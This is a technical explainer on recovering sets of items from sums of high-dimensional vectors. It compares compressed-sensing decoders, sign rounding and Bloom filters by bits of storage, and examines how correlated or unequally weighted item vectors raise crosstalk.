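Compressed sensing is the study of recovering long lists with few nonzero entries from a small number of sums. Its central result, as Garg and colleagues state it, is that some codebook with d of order k log(m/k) lets basis pursuit exactly recover every real-valued list with at most k nonzero entries. This is a uniform guarantee, for which a linear readout would need d to grow roughly as k².

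The usual proof relies on restricted isometry. A codebook has this property for j items, with constant γ, if every choice of j item vectors a₁, …, aⱼ and weights x₁, …, xⱼ satisfies

(1 − γ)(x₁² + … + xⱼ²) ≤ |x₁a₁ + … + xⱼaⱼ|² ≤ (1 + γ)(x₁² + … + xⱼ²).

If the vectors were orthogonal, the middle term would equal x₁² + … + xⱼ² exactly.

Two different lists with k nonzero entries each differ in at most 2k places. If the property holds for 2k items with γ below 1, the difference between their sums has a positive length, so the sums can't be equal. Basis pursuit needs a somewhat stronger condition to find the right list, and Vompa cites a proof that γ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41, is enough.

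Random codebooks satisfy the condition for the following reason:

1. For one group of 2k items, the probability that some weighted sum violates the bounds is at most exp(Ck − cd), where C and c are positive constants that depend on γ.
2. The number of such groups is at most (em/(2k))²ᵏ, where e is about 2.72. Its logarithm is of order k log(m/k).
3. By the union bound, all groups satisfy the bounds with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k).

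The dot-product test needs more dimensions because its failure probability for one set falls only as exp(−d/(8k)). Making the test work for all the sets at once then multiplies the required dimension by another factor of k. The squared length of a sum, by contrast, has a relative error of order 1/√d however many items the sum contains.

The theorem does not give the constant, but Summers-Stay and colleagues quote exact theoretical limits for 10,000 possible items:

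| Dimension | Largest k, most sets | Largest k, every set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | about 3 |
| 300 | 41 | about 11 |
| 600 | 97 | about 25 |

Requiring the decoder to work for every set, rather than for most sets, reduces k by a factor of about four at each of these dimensions. By comparison, the dot-product test with 10,000 random vectors works for every set only when the sets have at most four items, even in 1,000 dimensions.

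Low pairwise overlap guarantees much less. If no overlap exceeds μ, each stored item scores at least 1 − (k − 1)μ and each absent one at most kμ, so matching pursuit must pick a stored item when (2k − 1)μ < 1. This condition still holds after each subtraction, so the decoder recovers the whole set. But under the same condition, a simple threshold already separates stored items from absent ones, so the guarantee gives the stronger decoder no advantage.

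For 10,000 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, where μ is about 0.18, this argument covers sets of up to three items. A bound based on pairs has to allow for every overlap shifting a score in the same direction, whereas restricted isometry is a condition on whole combinations of vectors, in which positive and negative overlaps can cancel.

### How many dimensions each decoder needs

Radio engineers face the same decoding problem when many users share a channel. In *On-Off Random Access Channels*, Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2009) give each user a random codeword to send or withhold. The receiver gets the sum of the transmitted codewords plus noise and has to work out which users are active. The dot-product test corresponds to "single-user detection", which almost all commercial receivers used at the time. If every user transmits with more power, the background noise matters less, but the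 crosstalk grows with the signal. The simple receiver therefore stops improving, while one that decodes the users jointly can do better.

Fletcher and colleagues compare how many dimensions each decoder needs for reliable detection as the problem grows. The table shows the results of their formulas for 50 items out of 10,000, with equal weights and negligible noise. Their formulas are for complex vectors, and converting them to real vectors doubles the number of dimensions needed for every decoder except exhaustive search.

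| Decoder | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product test, best threshold | 2k(√ln(m − k) + √ln k)² | 2,510 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, proven sufficient | 4k ln m | 1,840 |
| Lasso | 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1 | 970 |
| Exhaustive search, weights unknown | k + 1 | 51 |

These are leading terms for very large problems, so a design with a 1% failure limit needs more dimensions. The lasso figure is a sharp threshold. Wainwright proves in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* that the lasso almost always succeeds above such a threshold and almost always fails below it. The figure for orthogonal matching pursuit is only an upper limit, and Fletcher and colleagues mention experiments suggesting that half as many dimensions may be enough.

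For typical sets, the lasso and matching pursuit reduce the number of dimensions needed by only a constant factor compared with the dot-product test, because the number grows roughly as k log m for all three methods. When one codebook has to work for every set, basis pursuit has a much larger advantage over the dot-product test.

### Measured gains in bits per dimension

Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, compared ten decoders on sequences stored in 500 dimensions. Each position held one symbol from an alphabet of 5, 15 or 100, and the sequences were up to 400 symbols long. For each length, they tested ten random sequences with each of 20 codebooks. They used the share of symbols read correctly to calculate the information recovered per dimension.

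The Wiener readout clearly beat the plain dot product with an alphabet of 5 symbols, but its advantage almost disappeared with 100. Explaining away read longer sequences almost perfectly, but its accuracy collapsed beyond a critical length because it subtracted too many wrong guesses. Subtracting one symbol at a time, starting with the most certain, extended the accurate range further and made the decline more gradual. Kleyko and colleagues measured certainty as the gap between the best and second-best scores at a position.

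The best results came from combining methods. In each round, the decoder reads the sequence once with the lasso and once with the Wiener readout plus subtraction. It keeps the version whose sum is closer to the stored sum, fixes the most certain symbol, subtracts it and starts the next round. The table gives the highest rates in bits per dimension.

| Alphabet | Previous best (2021) | Combined decoder |
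|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 symbols | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 symbols | 0.60 | 1.26 |

The dot product alone reaches only about half a bit per dimension with large alphabets. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, 1.26 bits per dimension is equivalent to reading about 95 symbols without error from 500 numbers. The rate can exceed 1 bit per dimension because each entry of the sum is a whole number with many possible values. With 95 vectors in the sum, an entry carries about 4.3 bits, so even the best decoder recovers less than a third of what the sum could convey.

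These rates are for sequences, where the decoder can use the fact that every position holds exactly one symbol. A plain set has no such constraint, so the rates do not apply to it directly.

### Codebooks designed for decoding

The decoders so far work with any codebook, but Deng and Raviv (2025), in *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery*, design the codebook to make decoding easy. Each item corresponds to a polynomial over a finite number system with N elements, and its codeword lists the polynomial's values at N points. Each of the N possible values has its own sign vector of length N, and these sign vectors are mutually orthogonal. The item vector joins the sign vectors for the N listed values, so d = N².

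With N = 32 and polynomials of degree at most 2, this gives 32,768 item vectors in 1,024 dimensions. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than two points, so no two vectors overlap by more than 2/32, or about 0.06. The largest overlap among the same number of random vectors would be about 0.19.

The decoder first treats each block of the sum separately. The vectors within a block are exactly orthogonal, so dot products give the number of stored items with each value there, and rounding to whole numbers removes moderate noise. The decoder then looks for polynomials that match these counts in all 32 blocks. An absent item shares at most two values with each stored item, so with up to 15 stored items, there are at least two blocks where no stored item has the same value as the absent one, which rules it out.

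Deng and Raviv find the polynomials with an algorithm from coding theory instead of testing each item in the codebook. The algorithm still works if a limited number of the counts are wrong. Avoiding item-by-item tests matters most for very large codebooks. For example, polynomials of degree at most 7 would give about 10¹² items in the same 1,024 dimensions, although the guarantee from the blocks would then cover only four stored items. The method can't decode sums of random or learned vectors, because they lack the polynomial structure.

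### What stronger decoders cost

Testing one item with a dot product takes 1,000 multiplications in the running example. Matching pursuit needs about 500 million, even to test one item, if it recomputes all 10,000 scores for each of the 50 picks. In the comparison by Kleyko and colleagues, the combined decoder used several orders of magnitude more operations than the dot product. Explaining away repeats the basic readout a number of times proportional to the sequence length, or to its square in the version that fixes one symbol at a time.

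Stronger decoders also need the whole codebook, whereas the dot-product test needs only the vector of the item being tested. A decoder can't subtract a stored item that is missing from the codebook, and Summers-Stay and colleagues note that the item's effect resembles noise. Researchers who study neural networks have to estimate the codebook first, for example with sparse autoencoders.

Early mistakes can cause later ones. Fletcher and colleagues show that if users deliberately transmit at different strengths, a receiver that subtracts the strongest first can in theory work with a dimension proportional to k, without the factor log m. But if the receiver misses a strong user, that user's signal interferes with detecting everyone after it, and in problems of realistic size the scheme can make performance worse. A decoder can guard against this by keeping several candidates for each symbol.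 Kleyko and colleagues tested a search that kept two, and it beat explaining away but did slightly worse than the combined decoder.

Noise from outside the memory is harder to remove, because no codebook entry accounts for it. *Thresholded Basis Pursuit* (2008) proves that a dimension of order k log(m/k) is still enough for a version of basis pursuit if the signal-to-noise ratio grows at least as fast as log m. When Kleyko and colleagues added heavy noise to their sums, the complex decoders lost their advantage. With small alphabets, the plain dot product was the first method to do better than guessing as the noise decreased, and subtraction based on it matched or beat the combined decoder.

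Rounding has a similar effect. When Kleyko and colleagues limited the entries of the sum to a fixed range, explaining away did worse than the same readout without subtraction, because subtraction relies on the stored vector being the exact sum. When the entries could only be −1, 0 or 1, the simple linear readouts performed best.

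## What storage costs in bits: rounding, sparse codes and Bloom filters

Comparing memories by their number of dimensions is fair only if every entry holds about the same amount of information. With unlimited precision, a single dimension could store any subset of 10,000 items without error. If item j is assigned the number 2ʲ and a set is stored as the sum of its items' numbers, the sum written in binary has a 1 in exactly the places that belong to stored items. But writing that sum takes 10,000 bits, as many as a checklist with one box per item.

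If we leave out the common factor of 1/√d, each entry in a sum of 20 sign vectors is an even number from −20 to 20. It has 21 possible values, so it fits in 5 bits. Values near zero are much more common than values near ±20, so a good compression code needs an average of 3.21 bits per entry. This average rises by about half a bit each time the number of stored items, k, doubles.

With 20 items stored in 1,000 dimensions and a threshold of ½, the dot-product test has a false-positive rate of about 2 in 10,000. Storing the sum takes 5,000 bits, or about 3,200 after compression. The rate of half a bit per dimension doesn't account for this storage.

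### Rounding each entry to its sign

The simplest way to save bits is to replace every entry of the finished sum with its sign, choosing a random sign for zeros, so that each entry takes one bit. We still test an item by taking a dot product, now between the item's signs and the rounded signs, and dividing by d.

Rounding turns each entry into a majority vote among the k stored items. Suppose k is odd. The other k − 1 items then cast an even number of votes. If their votes are tied, the item being tested decides the outcome. If not, the margin is at least 2, so its vote changes nothing and the result agrees with it only half of the time. The average product of the item's sign and the rounded entry is therefore the probability of a tie among the others. For large k, this is approximately

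√(2/(πk)).

This is the score of a stored item, which was 1 before rounding. An even k gives nearly the same value, because the item's vote can then create or break a tie. For 20 items, the exact signal is 0.176 and the formula gives 0.178. The published proof by Clarkson and colleagues mishandles ties and so gives a signal twice this size for even k, but their theorem relies only on the smaller value.

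An absent item agrees with each rounded entry half the time, so its score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, however many items are stored. The signal is √(2d/(πk)) standard deviations, compared with √(d/k) for the full sum. Restoring the original error rates requires π/2 (about 1.57) times as many dimensions. For 20 items, this is 1,570 dimensions by the formula and about 1,610 with the exact signal. Each dimension now takes one bit, so the total is about half the size of the compressed full sum.

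In the simulations by Schlegel and colleagues, the factor for 15 items was about 1.7, a little more than the formula predicts.

Clarkson and colleagues prove that the k log m rule still holds after rounding, with a dimension of order k·log(m/δ) sufficient for a per-set guarantee. Their threshold is √(2·ln(2m/δ)/d), which does not depend on k, so the set can be read without knowing its size. Combining their argument with the signal √(2/(πk)) shows that 4πk·ln(2m/δ) dimensions are enough, which is π/2 times Vompa's bound for the full sum at threshold ½. For 20 items out of 10,000 and δ = 0.01, rounding raises the requirement from 2,320 dimensions to about 3,650.

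### Rounding after every addition

The factor of π/2 applies only if all the items are added before rounding. A device that can store only one bit per entry might instead round after each new item, which makes older items fade exponentially.

When two signs are equal, their rounded sum is the same sign, and when they differ, it is either sign with equal probability. On average, the result is half the sum of the two signs, so each new item enters the memory with a signal of ½ and halves the signal of everything already there. Clarkson and colleagues state as a lemma that, after k vectors, an entry of the memory agrees with the same entry of the first vector with probability ½ + 1/2ᵏ, which is a signal of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

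With 20 items, the oldest item's signal is about 2 in a million. Detecting it at the error rates used here would take about 14 trillion dimensions. With 1,610 dimensions and a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at 2 in 10,000, the test almost always detects the last two items added. It detects the third from last about 93% of the time and the fourth from last about 15%.

The order of the additions also matters, because rounding makes addition non-associative. If 16 items are merged pairwise in four rounds, with rounding after each, every item's signal halves four times, to 1/16. Adding all 16 before rounding leaves a signal of 0.196, which needs only about a tenth as many dimensions. A device can avoid the loss by keeping whole-number counters until the set is complete.

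### Clipping the entries

Between these extremes, a memory can store each entry as a whole number and clip it, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* notes that clipping to a range of order √k loses almost no accuracy, because few entries of a random sum are much larger than √k. The table shows the storage needed for 20 items at a false-positive rate of 2 in 10,000, calculated from the exact distribution of the entries and a normal approximation for the scores.

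| Entries | Possible values | Dimensions | Bits, fixed width | Bits, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 21 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,200 |
| Clipped at ±6 | 7 | 1,050 | 3,160 | 2,940 |
| Clipped at ±2 | 3 | 1,330 | 2,650 | 1,980 |
| Rounded to signs | 2 | 1,610 | 1,610 | 1,610 |

Clipping entries at ±6 increases the required dimension by only 5% and reduces storage from 5 bits per entry to 3. The coarsest entries use the fewest bits in total, even though they need the most dimensions, so for the plain dot-product test, extra dimensions are a better use of bits than extra precision. Decoders that subtract stored items still need the exact sum.

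### How a Bloom filter works

Computer scientists usually store approximate sets in a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970. *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) describes his original use for it, a program that hyphenates words. Simple rules hyphenate most words correctly, but about one in ten needs a table look-up. The filter stores these exceptions, and a false positive only causes an unnecessary look-up.

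The filter is a row of d bits, all 0 at first. A hash function is a fixed calculation that assigns each item a seemingly random position in the row. With h hash functions, each item has h positions.

1. To store an item, set the bits at its h positions to 1. A bit that is already 1 stays 1.
2. To test an item, look at its h positions. If any of them holds a 0, the item is absent. If all of them hold a 1, declare it present.

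Suppose a filter has 12 bits and two positions per item. Apples have positions 3 and 8, and bread has positions 8 and 11, so storing apples and bread changes bits 3, 8 and 11 from 0 to 1. Cheese has positions 5 and 11. Bit 5 is 0, so cheese can't be in the set. Milk has positions 3 and 11, which are both 1, so the filter wrongly accepts it.

False negatives can't occur, because storing an item sets all its bits to 1 and later additions never change a 1 back to 0.

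The false-positive rate depends on how full the filter is. Each of the hk hash values misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/d, so the bit is still 0 after k items with probability (1 − 1/d)ʰᵏ, which is close to exp(−hk/d). An absent item passes only if all h of its positions hold a 1. Writing ε for the false-positive rate from here on,

ε ≈ (1 − exp(−hk/d))ʰ.

With more positions per item, an absent item has more chances of hitting a 0, but the filter also fills up faster. To find the best balance, let p be the share of bits that are still 0. The logarithm of ε is then −(d/k)·ln(p)·ln(1 − p). This expression is symmetric in p and 1 − p, and it is lowest at p = ½. The best filter is therefore half full, which takes

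h = (d/k)·ln 2

positions per item and gives ε = (½)ʰ. Solving for d gives a length of k·log₂(1/ε)/ln 2, or 1.44·log₂(1/ε) bits per item. Eight bits per item give a false-positive rate of about 2%, and about ten bits give 1%. For 20 items and a rate of 2 in 10,000, the filter needs 355 bits, with 12 positions per item.

### Bloom filters as sums of sparse vectors

A Bloom filter is also a sum vector. Each item vector has a 1 at the item's h positions and a 0 everywhere else. The sum of the stored items' vectors shows how many stored items use each position, and capping every entry at 1 produces the Bloom filter. An item passes the membership test if the dot product of its vector with the capped sum reaches the threshold h, the highest possible value. According to Clarkson and colleagues, researchers in hyperdimensional computing independently invented the same structure under the name "binary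 sparse distributed codes".

Crosstalk here can raise a score but never lower it, because no entry is negative, so a stored item always passes. In the 355-bit filter, each item sets 12 positions and two items have an average of 0.4 positions in common, so their vectors are near-orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.03. But the overlaps can't cancel, so without the cap an absent item would score about 8 out of 12 from crosstalk alone. The cap lowers this to about 6, and a false positive requires a full 12.

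Leaving out the cap gives a counting Bloom filter, which also supports deletion. In a plain filter, changing an item's bits back to 0 might also clear a bit that another item uses. In a counting filter, adding an item raises its h counters by 1, and deleting it lowers them by 1. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that 4 bits per counter are enough for most uses, since the probability that any counter reaches 16 is below 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ times the number of counters. With 4-bit counters, the example would take 1,420 bits, or about 560 after compression.

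Deletion is safe only for items that are in the set. *CommonSense* (2025) points out that deleting a false positive can cause false negatives for items that remain. In the example, about 8 of the false positive's 12 counters would drop from 1 to 0, and the test would miss about 7 of the 20 stored items. The same mistake in a full sum of sign vectors adds only one more crosstalk term to every score.

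*Autoscaling Bloom Filter* (2017) generalises the counting filter by converting its counters to bits, setting an entry to 1 only if its count exceeds an adjustable threshold. A threshold of zero gives the ordinary Bloom filter. A higher threshold leaves fewer 1s in an overfull filter, which reduces false positives, but some stored items may then fail the test.

### The fewest bits any method needs

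Any method that accepts every stored item, and absent items at a rate of at most ε, needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per item when the number of possible items is very large. Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou (2025), in *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal*, trace this bound to work from 1978 by Carter and colleagues, *Exact and Approximate Membership Testers*. Broder and Mitzenmacher derive it by counting:

1. A memory of B bits has 2ᴮ possible states, and each state determines which items the test accepts.
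2. A state that represents a set of k items accepts those k and at most a share ε of the other m − k, so it accepts at most k + ε(m − k) items in total.
3. The same state can represent other sets too, but only sets of k items chosen from those it accepts.
4. The states must together cover all possible sets of k items, so 2ᴮ is at least the number of ways to choose k items from m, divided by the number of ways to choose k from k + ε(m − k).

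When εm is much larger than k, this ratio is about (1/ε)ᵏ, which gives B ≥ k·log₂(1/ε). The length of an item's name makes no difference, so a filter for long web addresses needs no more bits than one for short words.

A Bloom filter therefore uses 1.44 times as many bits as the bound. *ZOR filters* (2026) still uses this 44% overhead as the baseline for newer designs. It also notes that speed often matters more than space. A Bloom filter scatters each item's bits across memory, which makes them slow for modern processors to fetch. Variants that keep an item's bits close together are faster but take 20–40% more space for the same error rate.

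A table of fingerprints can meet the bound for a set that never changes. Broder and Mitzenmacher describe a scheme in which a specially constructed hash function gives each stored item its own slot, which holds a random j-bit code for the item. An absent item matches the code in its slot with probability 1/2ʲ, so the table achieves ε = 1/2ʲ with j bits per item, not counting the space for the hash function. Any change to the set requires a new hash function.

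Sets that change need more space than fixed ones. Kuszmaul and colleagues prove that when ε is small, a filter that supports insertion and deletion with no false negatives needs about log₂(1/ε) + 1.44 bits per item. A Bloom filter multiplies log₂(1/ε) by 1.44 instead of adding it. Existing designs reach the proven limit by giving each item a random number between 1 and k/ε and storing the numbers compactly, so the proof settles a question open for nearly five decades.

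Compressing a Bloom filter also brings it closer to the bound. A half-full filter can't be compressed because its bits look random, but a longer, emptier one can. In an example from Broder and Mitzenmacher, an ordinary filter with 16 bits per item has a false-positive rate of 0.046%. A filter that has 48 bits per item and sets only three positions per item compresses to just under 16 bits per item and has a rate of 0.022%.

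The dot-product test also allows false negatives, which might seem to permit a smaller memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate the exact saving for very large universes of possible items. If β is the false-negative rate, the minimum number of bits per item is

(1 − β)·log₂((1 − β)/ε) + β·log₂(β/(1 − ε)).

With β = 0, this minimum is log₂(1/ε), or 12.3 bits in the example. Missing one stored item in ten lowers it to 10.6 bits. The full sum with a threshold of ½ makes both kinds of error, but its false-negative rate is only 0.014%, which lowers the minimum by less than 0.01 bits.

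Guo and Li also show that a filter with no false negatives needs only a finite number of bits per item, even in an unlimited universe. If the filter must instead have no false positives, the bits needed per item grow without limit as the universe grows, however many stored items it misses, unless it misses all of them.

### Four formats compared

The table shows the bits needed to store a set of 20 items out of 10,000, with a false-positive rate of 2 in 10,000 for the last three formats. These counts exclude the codebook and the hash functions.

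| Format | Entries | Bits | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the set exactly | – | 205 | 0 |
| Bloom filter | 355 | 355 | 0 |
| Sum rounded to signs | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0.016% |
| Full sum of sign vectors | 1,000 | 3,200 | 0.014% |

Naming the set means numbering all 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets and storing the number of the right one. This takes the fewest bits and makes no errors. A plain list of 20 item numbers, at 14 bits each, takes only 280 bits.

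The formula 20 × log₂(5,000), which gives 246 bits, is a valid lower bound only when εm is much larger than k. Here εm is 2, and the full counting argument gives 197 bits, so the exact format can use fewer than 246 bits without breaking the lower bound. A filter that accepts the 20 stored items and about two others specifies the set almost as precisely as an exact list, so it can save only about 8 bits. *ChainedFilter* (2023) gives a single formula for both exact storage in a limited universe and approximate storage in an unlimited one.

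Approximate formats become worthwhile as the number of possible items, m, grows. At a fixed false-positive rate, the Bloom filter takes 355 bits whatever the value of m, while the exact name grows by about 66 bits for each tenfold increase in m. The Bloom filter is smaller once m exceeds about 1.8 million. But testing every possible item at that size would produce about 360 false positives, so the filter is better suited to checking single items than to listing the set.

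The sums remain larger than the Bloom filter for any m, because at a fixed false-positive rate none of these lengths depends on m. Testing for an item is also slower with the sums, because a dot product uses every entry. A half-full Bloom filter needs about two look-ups on average to test for an absent item, since the test can stop at the first 0.

### What a sum offers for the extra bits

The main advantage of a sum is graded similarity. If two item vectors agree in three quarters of their signs, their dot product is ½, so storing one gives the other a score of about ½. A query can therefore find an item that is similar but not identical to the one requested. Schlegel and colleagues give the example of asking for a country's "monetary unit" when the memory holds "currency". Similar items need vectors designed or learned to be similar, because random vectors don't reflect similarity between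 items. Ordinary hash functions scatter similar items to unrelated positions, though Clarkson and colleagues mention a "distance sensitive" Bloom filter that preserves some similarity.

Bloom filters, like sums of sign vectors, can be used to estimate how many items two sets share. The estimate comes from counting the positions where both filters hold a 1, then correcting for coincidences. Clarkson and colleagues found no earlier rigorous analysis of this method and supply one. Setting each bit to 1 if it is 1 in either filter gives exactly the filter of the combined set. This is an advantage over sum vectors, which count shared items twice when added.

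Items can be deleted from the full sum but not from the rounded sum or the plain Bloom filter, which don't keep the necessary counts. A counting Bloom filter also allows deletion and takes at most 1,420 bits. The full sum takes more space, but deleting an item that was never stored affects it much less.

Sums also tolerate damage well. As Schlegel and colleagues note, no single bit represents a particular property, so one wrong bit can't change a property. Suppose a random 10% of the bits in each memory flip. A stored item passes the Bloom filter's test only if all 12 of its bits survive, so the filter misses about 72% of the set. The rounded sum keeps 80% of its signal and, with the same threshold as before, misses about 1.6% of the set. Its false-positive rate does not change.

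If the only goal is to tolerate damage, an error-correcting code takes fewer bits. In theory, the best codes protect a long message against 10% random flips by making it about 1.9 times as long. At that rate, a protected Bloom filter would take about 670 bits and a protected exact name about 390, although practical codes for such short messages need more. But the reader has to correct the errors before using a protected memory, while the dot-product test works directly on a damaged sum.

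## Correlated items, unequal weights and background noise

The earlier error rates come from a crosstalk standard deviation of √(k/d), which rests on four assumptions:

- The item vectors are random and independent, with entries that average zero.
- Every stored item has the same weight in the sum.
- The choice of set does not depend on the codebook.
- The sum contains nothing except the stored items.

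Unequal weights and background noise only raise the variance of crosstalk, as storing more items would. Correlated vectors can also give crosstalk a nonzero average. This does more harm because the average grows in proportion to k, the number of stored items, while the standard deviation grows only as √k.

### A direction that all items share

Suppose a coin that lands heads 61% of the time picks the signs of the entries in 10,000 item vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Before the division by √1,000, each entry has a mean of 0.224, so two vectors overlap by 0.224², or 0.05, on average. With 20 stored items, the random parts of the overlaps mostly cancel, but the averages add up. An absent item scores about 20 × 0.05 = 1, and a stored one scores about 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. At a threshold of ½, the test wrongly accepts about 9,930 of the 9,980 absent items.

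Frady and colleagues derive the same shift from the mean of the entries. If the average overlap is c and k items are stored, the shift for an absent item is ck. With c = 0.05, storing 80 items instead of 20 raises the shift from 1 to 4, whereas the standard deviation of ordinary crosstalk doubles. At k = 20, an average overlap of 0.007 would shift absent items by one standard deviation of the crosstalk, although single pairs of random vectors typically overlap by 0.032.

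Raising the threshold to 1.475, halfway between the two means, still leaves about 74 false positives, compared with 2 for a fair coin. Some vectors happen to get more heads than others, so they contain more of the shared direction, and this difference is also multiplied by k. This raises the standard deviation for absent items from 0.141 to 0.195. The variance formula of Frady and colleagues omits this effect, so their conclusion that accuracy does not depend on the distribution of the entries holds only for entries that average zero, as in the standard schemes.

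Removing the shared direction from each test vector solves the problem. Let u be the unit vector along the average of the codebook. We test an item with vector a by using a − (a · u)u in place of a. This vector is orthogonal to u, so the shared part of the sum adds nothing to the score for any k. Absent items now average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.134, and stored items average 0.95. A threshold of 0.475 gives 2 false positives, as with a fair coin. The correction uses up one of the 1,000 dimensions and doesn't change the stored sum.

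Vectors learned from text have a large shared part. Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that the average vector was 25% to 54% as long as a typical word's vector in five collections of English word vectors. If we scale typical vectors to length 1, two words overlap by about 0.06 to 0.29 on average. For GloVe, a widely used collection, the average overlap is 0.14, so seven stored words would give an absent word a score of about 1.

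A few directions still dominated these word vectors after the average was subtracted, so the vectors did not behave like random ones. The top two directions largely reflected word frequency. Mu and Viswanath removed the average and then the top two or three directions. When they compared sentences by the averages of their processed word vectors, results improved by an average of 4% across 21 datasets. They did not test set membership.

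### Groups of related items

Overlaps that differ between groups of items are harder to correct for. Suppose a codebook has 100 topics of 100 words each, and words on the same topic overlap by 0.3. A set of 20 words contains five about cooking and 15 from 15 other topics. An absent cooking word scores about 1.5, while a stored word from one of the other topics scores about 1, so no single threshold separates stored words from absent ones.

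Removing all 100 topic directions from the test vectors helps, but removing the average of the whole codebook does not, because each topic has its own direction. Removing the topic directions uses up a tenth of the dimensions, and with the threshold halfway between the two means, the test makes about four false positives instead of two. Removing them also eliminates the similarity between related words, which is often the reason for using learned vectors.

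The same problem occurs in associative memories, networks that recover a complete stored pattern from a partial or damaged one. These networks superimpose patterns in the strengths of the connections between neurons. *Uninformative memories will prevail* (2007) attributes the collapse of such a memory partly to noise with a nonzero mean, which grows with the number of patterns. The proposed remedy adjusts each connection for the "popularity" of its neurons, the share of patterns in which each neuron is active.

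A nonzero mean can change how fast capacity grows with the size of the network. *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (Sakurai, Shimokawa and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which groups of n neurons interact. With n = 4 and N neurons, capacity is of order N³/ln N for patterns with equal numbers of the two values, but at most of order N² when one value is more common. In the paper's Gaussian approximation, a correction that cancels the average crosstalk restores growth of order N³/ln N.

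If the correlations have no simple form, a network can use the full table of correlations between patterns. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes one such rule, which eliminates crosstalk and lets a network of N neurons store N patterns. Like the exact linear readouts for sums, it works only while there are no more patterns than dimensions. Corrections that need less computation also help. The plain Hebbian rule strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. In *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026), correlated data reduced this rule's capacity more than that of most other rules. A covariance rule, which subtracts average activity, was among the least affected.

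### When overlap helps

Items can also be correlated in that they tend to occur together. This does not change the error rates if the item vectors are random. But learned vectors for such items may overlap, as in the earlier example of "Christmas" and "December", which makes some sets easier to read and others harder.

Suppose these two words overlap by 0.4 and all other overlaps are random. The table shows the test for "Christmas" in 1,000 dimensions with about 50 stored words. The threshold is 0.7 with the overlap and 0.5 without it.

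| Stored | Average score with overlap | Error rate with overlap | Error rate without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1.4 | 0.09% | 1.3% |
| Neither word | 0 | 0.09% | 1.3% |
| Only "Christmas" | 1.0 | 9% | 1.3% |
| Only "December" | 0.4 | 9% | 1.3% |

The overlap makes errors about 14 times rarer when both words appear or neither does, and seven times more common when only one appears. It reduces the overall error rate as long as only one word appears in fewer than about 13% of cases.

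Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, observed this trade-off in trained networks. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text appeared in each passage, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. They then trained a network to compress each list of words into a smaller vector and reconstruct the list from it. The compressed vector is a weighted sum of learned word vectors. To reconstruct a word, the network takes the dot product of that word's vector with the sum, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero.

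When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reconstructed value was 0.2 instead of the correct 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" supplied much of the missing 0.8 when they were also present. The reconstruction was better than for the word alone in 81% of the test passages containing "Christmas". For "Beatles", the network explained more than half of the variance in real passages but almost none when the word appeared alone.

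The linear case shows why such reconstructions can work. If the word lists vary in no more than d independent directions, a network without the final nonlinear step can reconstruct them perfectly with word vectors whose squared lengths add up to d. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared length is 0.1. A typical word then supplies a tenth of its own signal, and the words that occur with it supply the rest. Keeping every word's own signal at full strength would require a total squared length of 10,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the solution with the smaller total.

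Real text only approximately meets this condition, so related words also raise the scores of absent ones. Prieto and colleagues found that the network suppressed these false positives with a negative bias, which also lowered its reconstruction of "Christmas" in unusual contexts. It could not reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, without related weather terms. Because the network's reconstruction of a word depends partly on context, its accuracy on ordinary text does not reliably predict its accuracy on unusual combinations. In the extreme case, two items share one direction and no decoder can distinguish them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that correlated features sometimes merge in this way.

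### Unequal weights

If item j has weight wⱼ, the sum vector is w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ. A stored item's score then averages its own weight. Crosstalk in an absent item's score has variance

(w₁² + … + wₖ²)/d,

as Vompa's analysis also shows. Because the weights are squared, an item with weight 10 causes as much crosstalk as 100 items with weight 1.

Adding one item of weight 10 to a set of 20 ordinary items in 1,000 dimensions raises the standard deviation of the crosstalk from 0.141 to 0.346. At a threshold of ½, the expected number of false positives rises from 2 to about 740. The strong item is easy to identify because its score is about 10 ± 0.14. Subtracting it at that estimated weight removes nearly all of its crosstalk.

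Many weak items can cause as much crosstalk as one strong item. If each of the other 9,980 items in the codebook is present with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, their squared weights add up to about 100, the same as the strong item's squared weight. But a decoder can't find and subtract the weak items, because each has a signal of only 0.1 against crosstalk of 0.346.

Signal engineers call a similar effect noise folding. Random fluctuations in all m items before the addition end up in only d dimensions. *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing* (2011) shows that this divides the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to m/d, so halving the number of dimensions halves the ratio. According to *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011), no recovery algorithm can avoid this loss when the fluctuations are Gaussian. Many small weights in a list have a similar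 effect even without noise.

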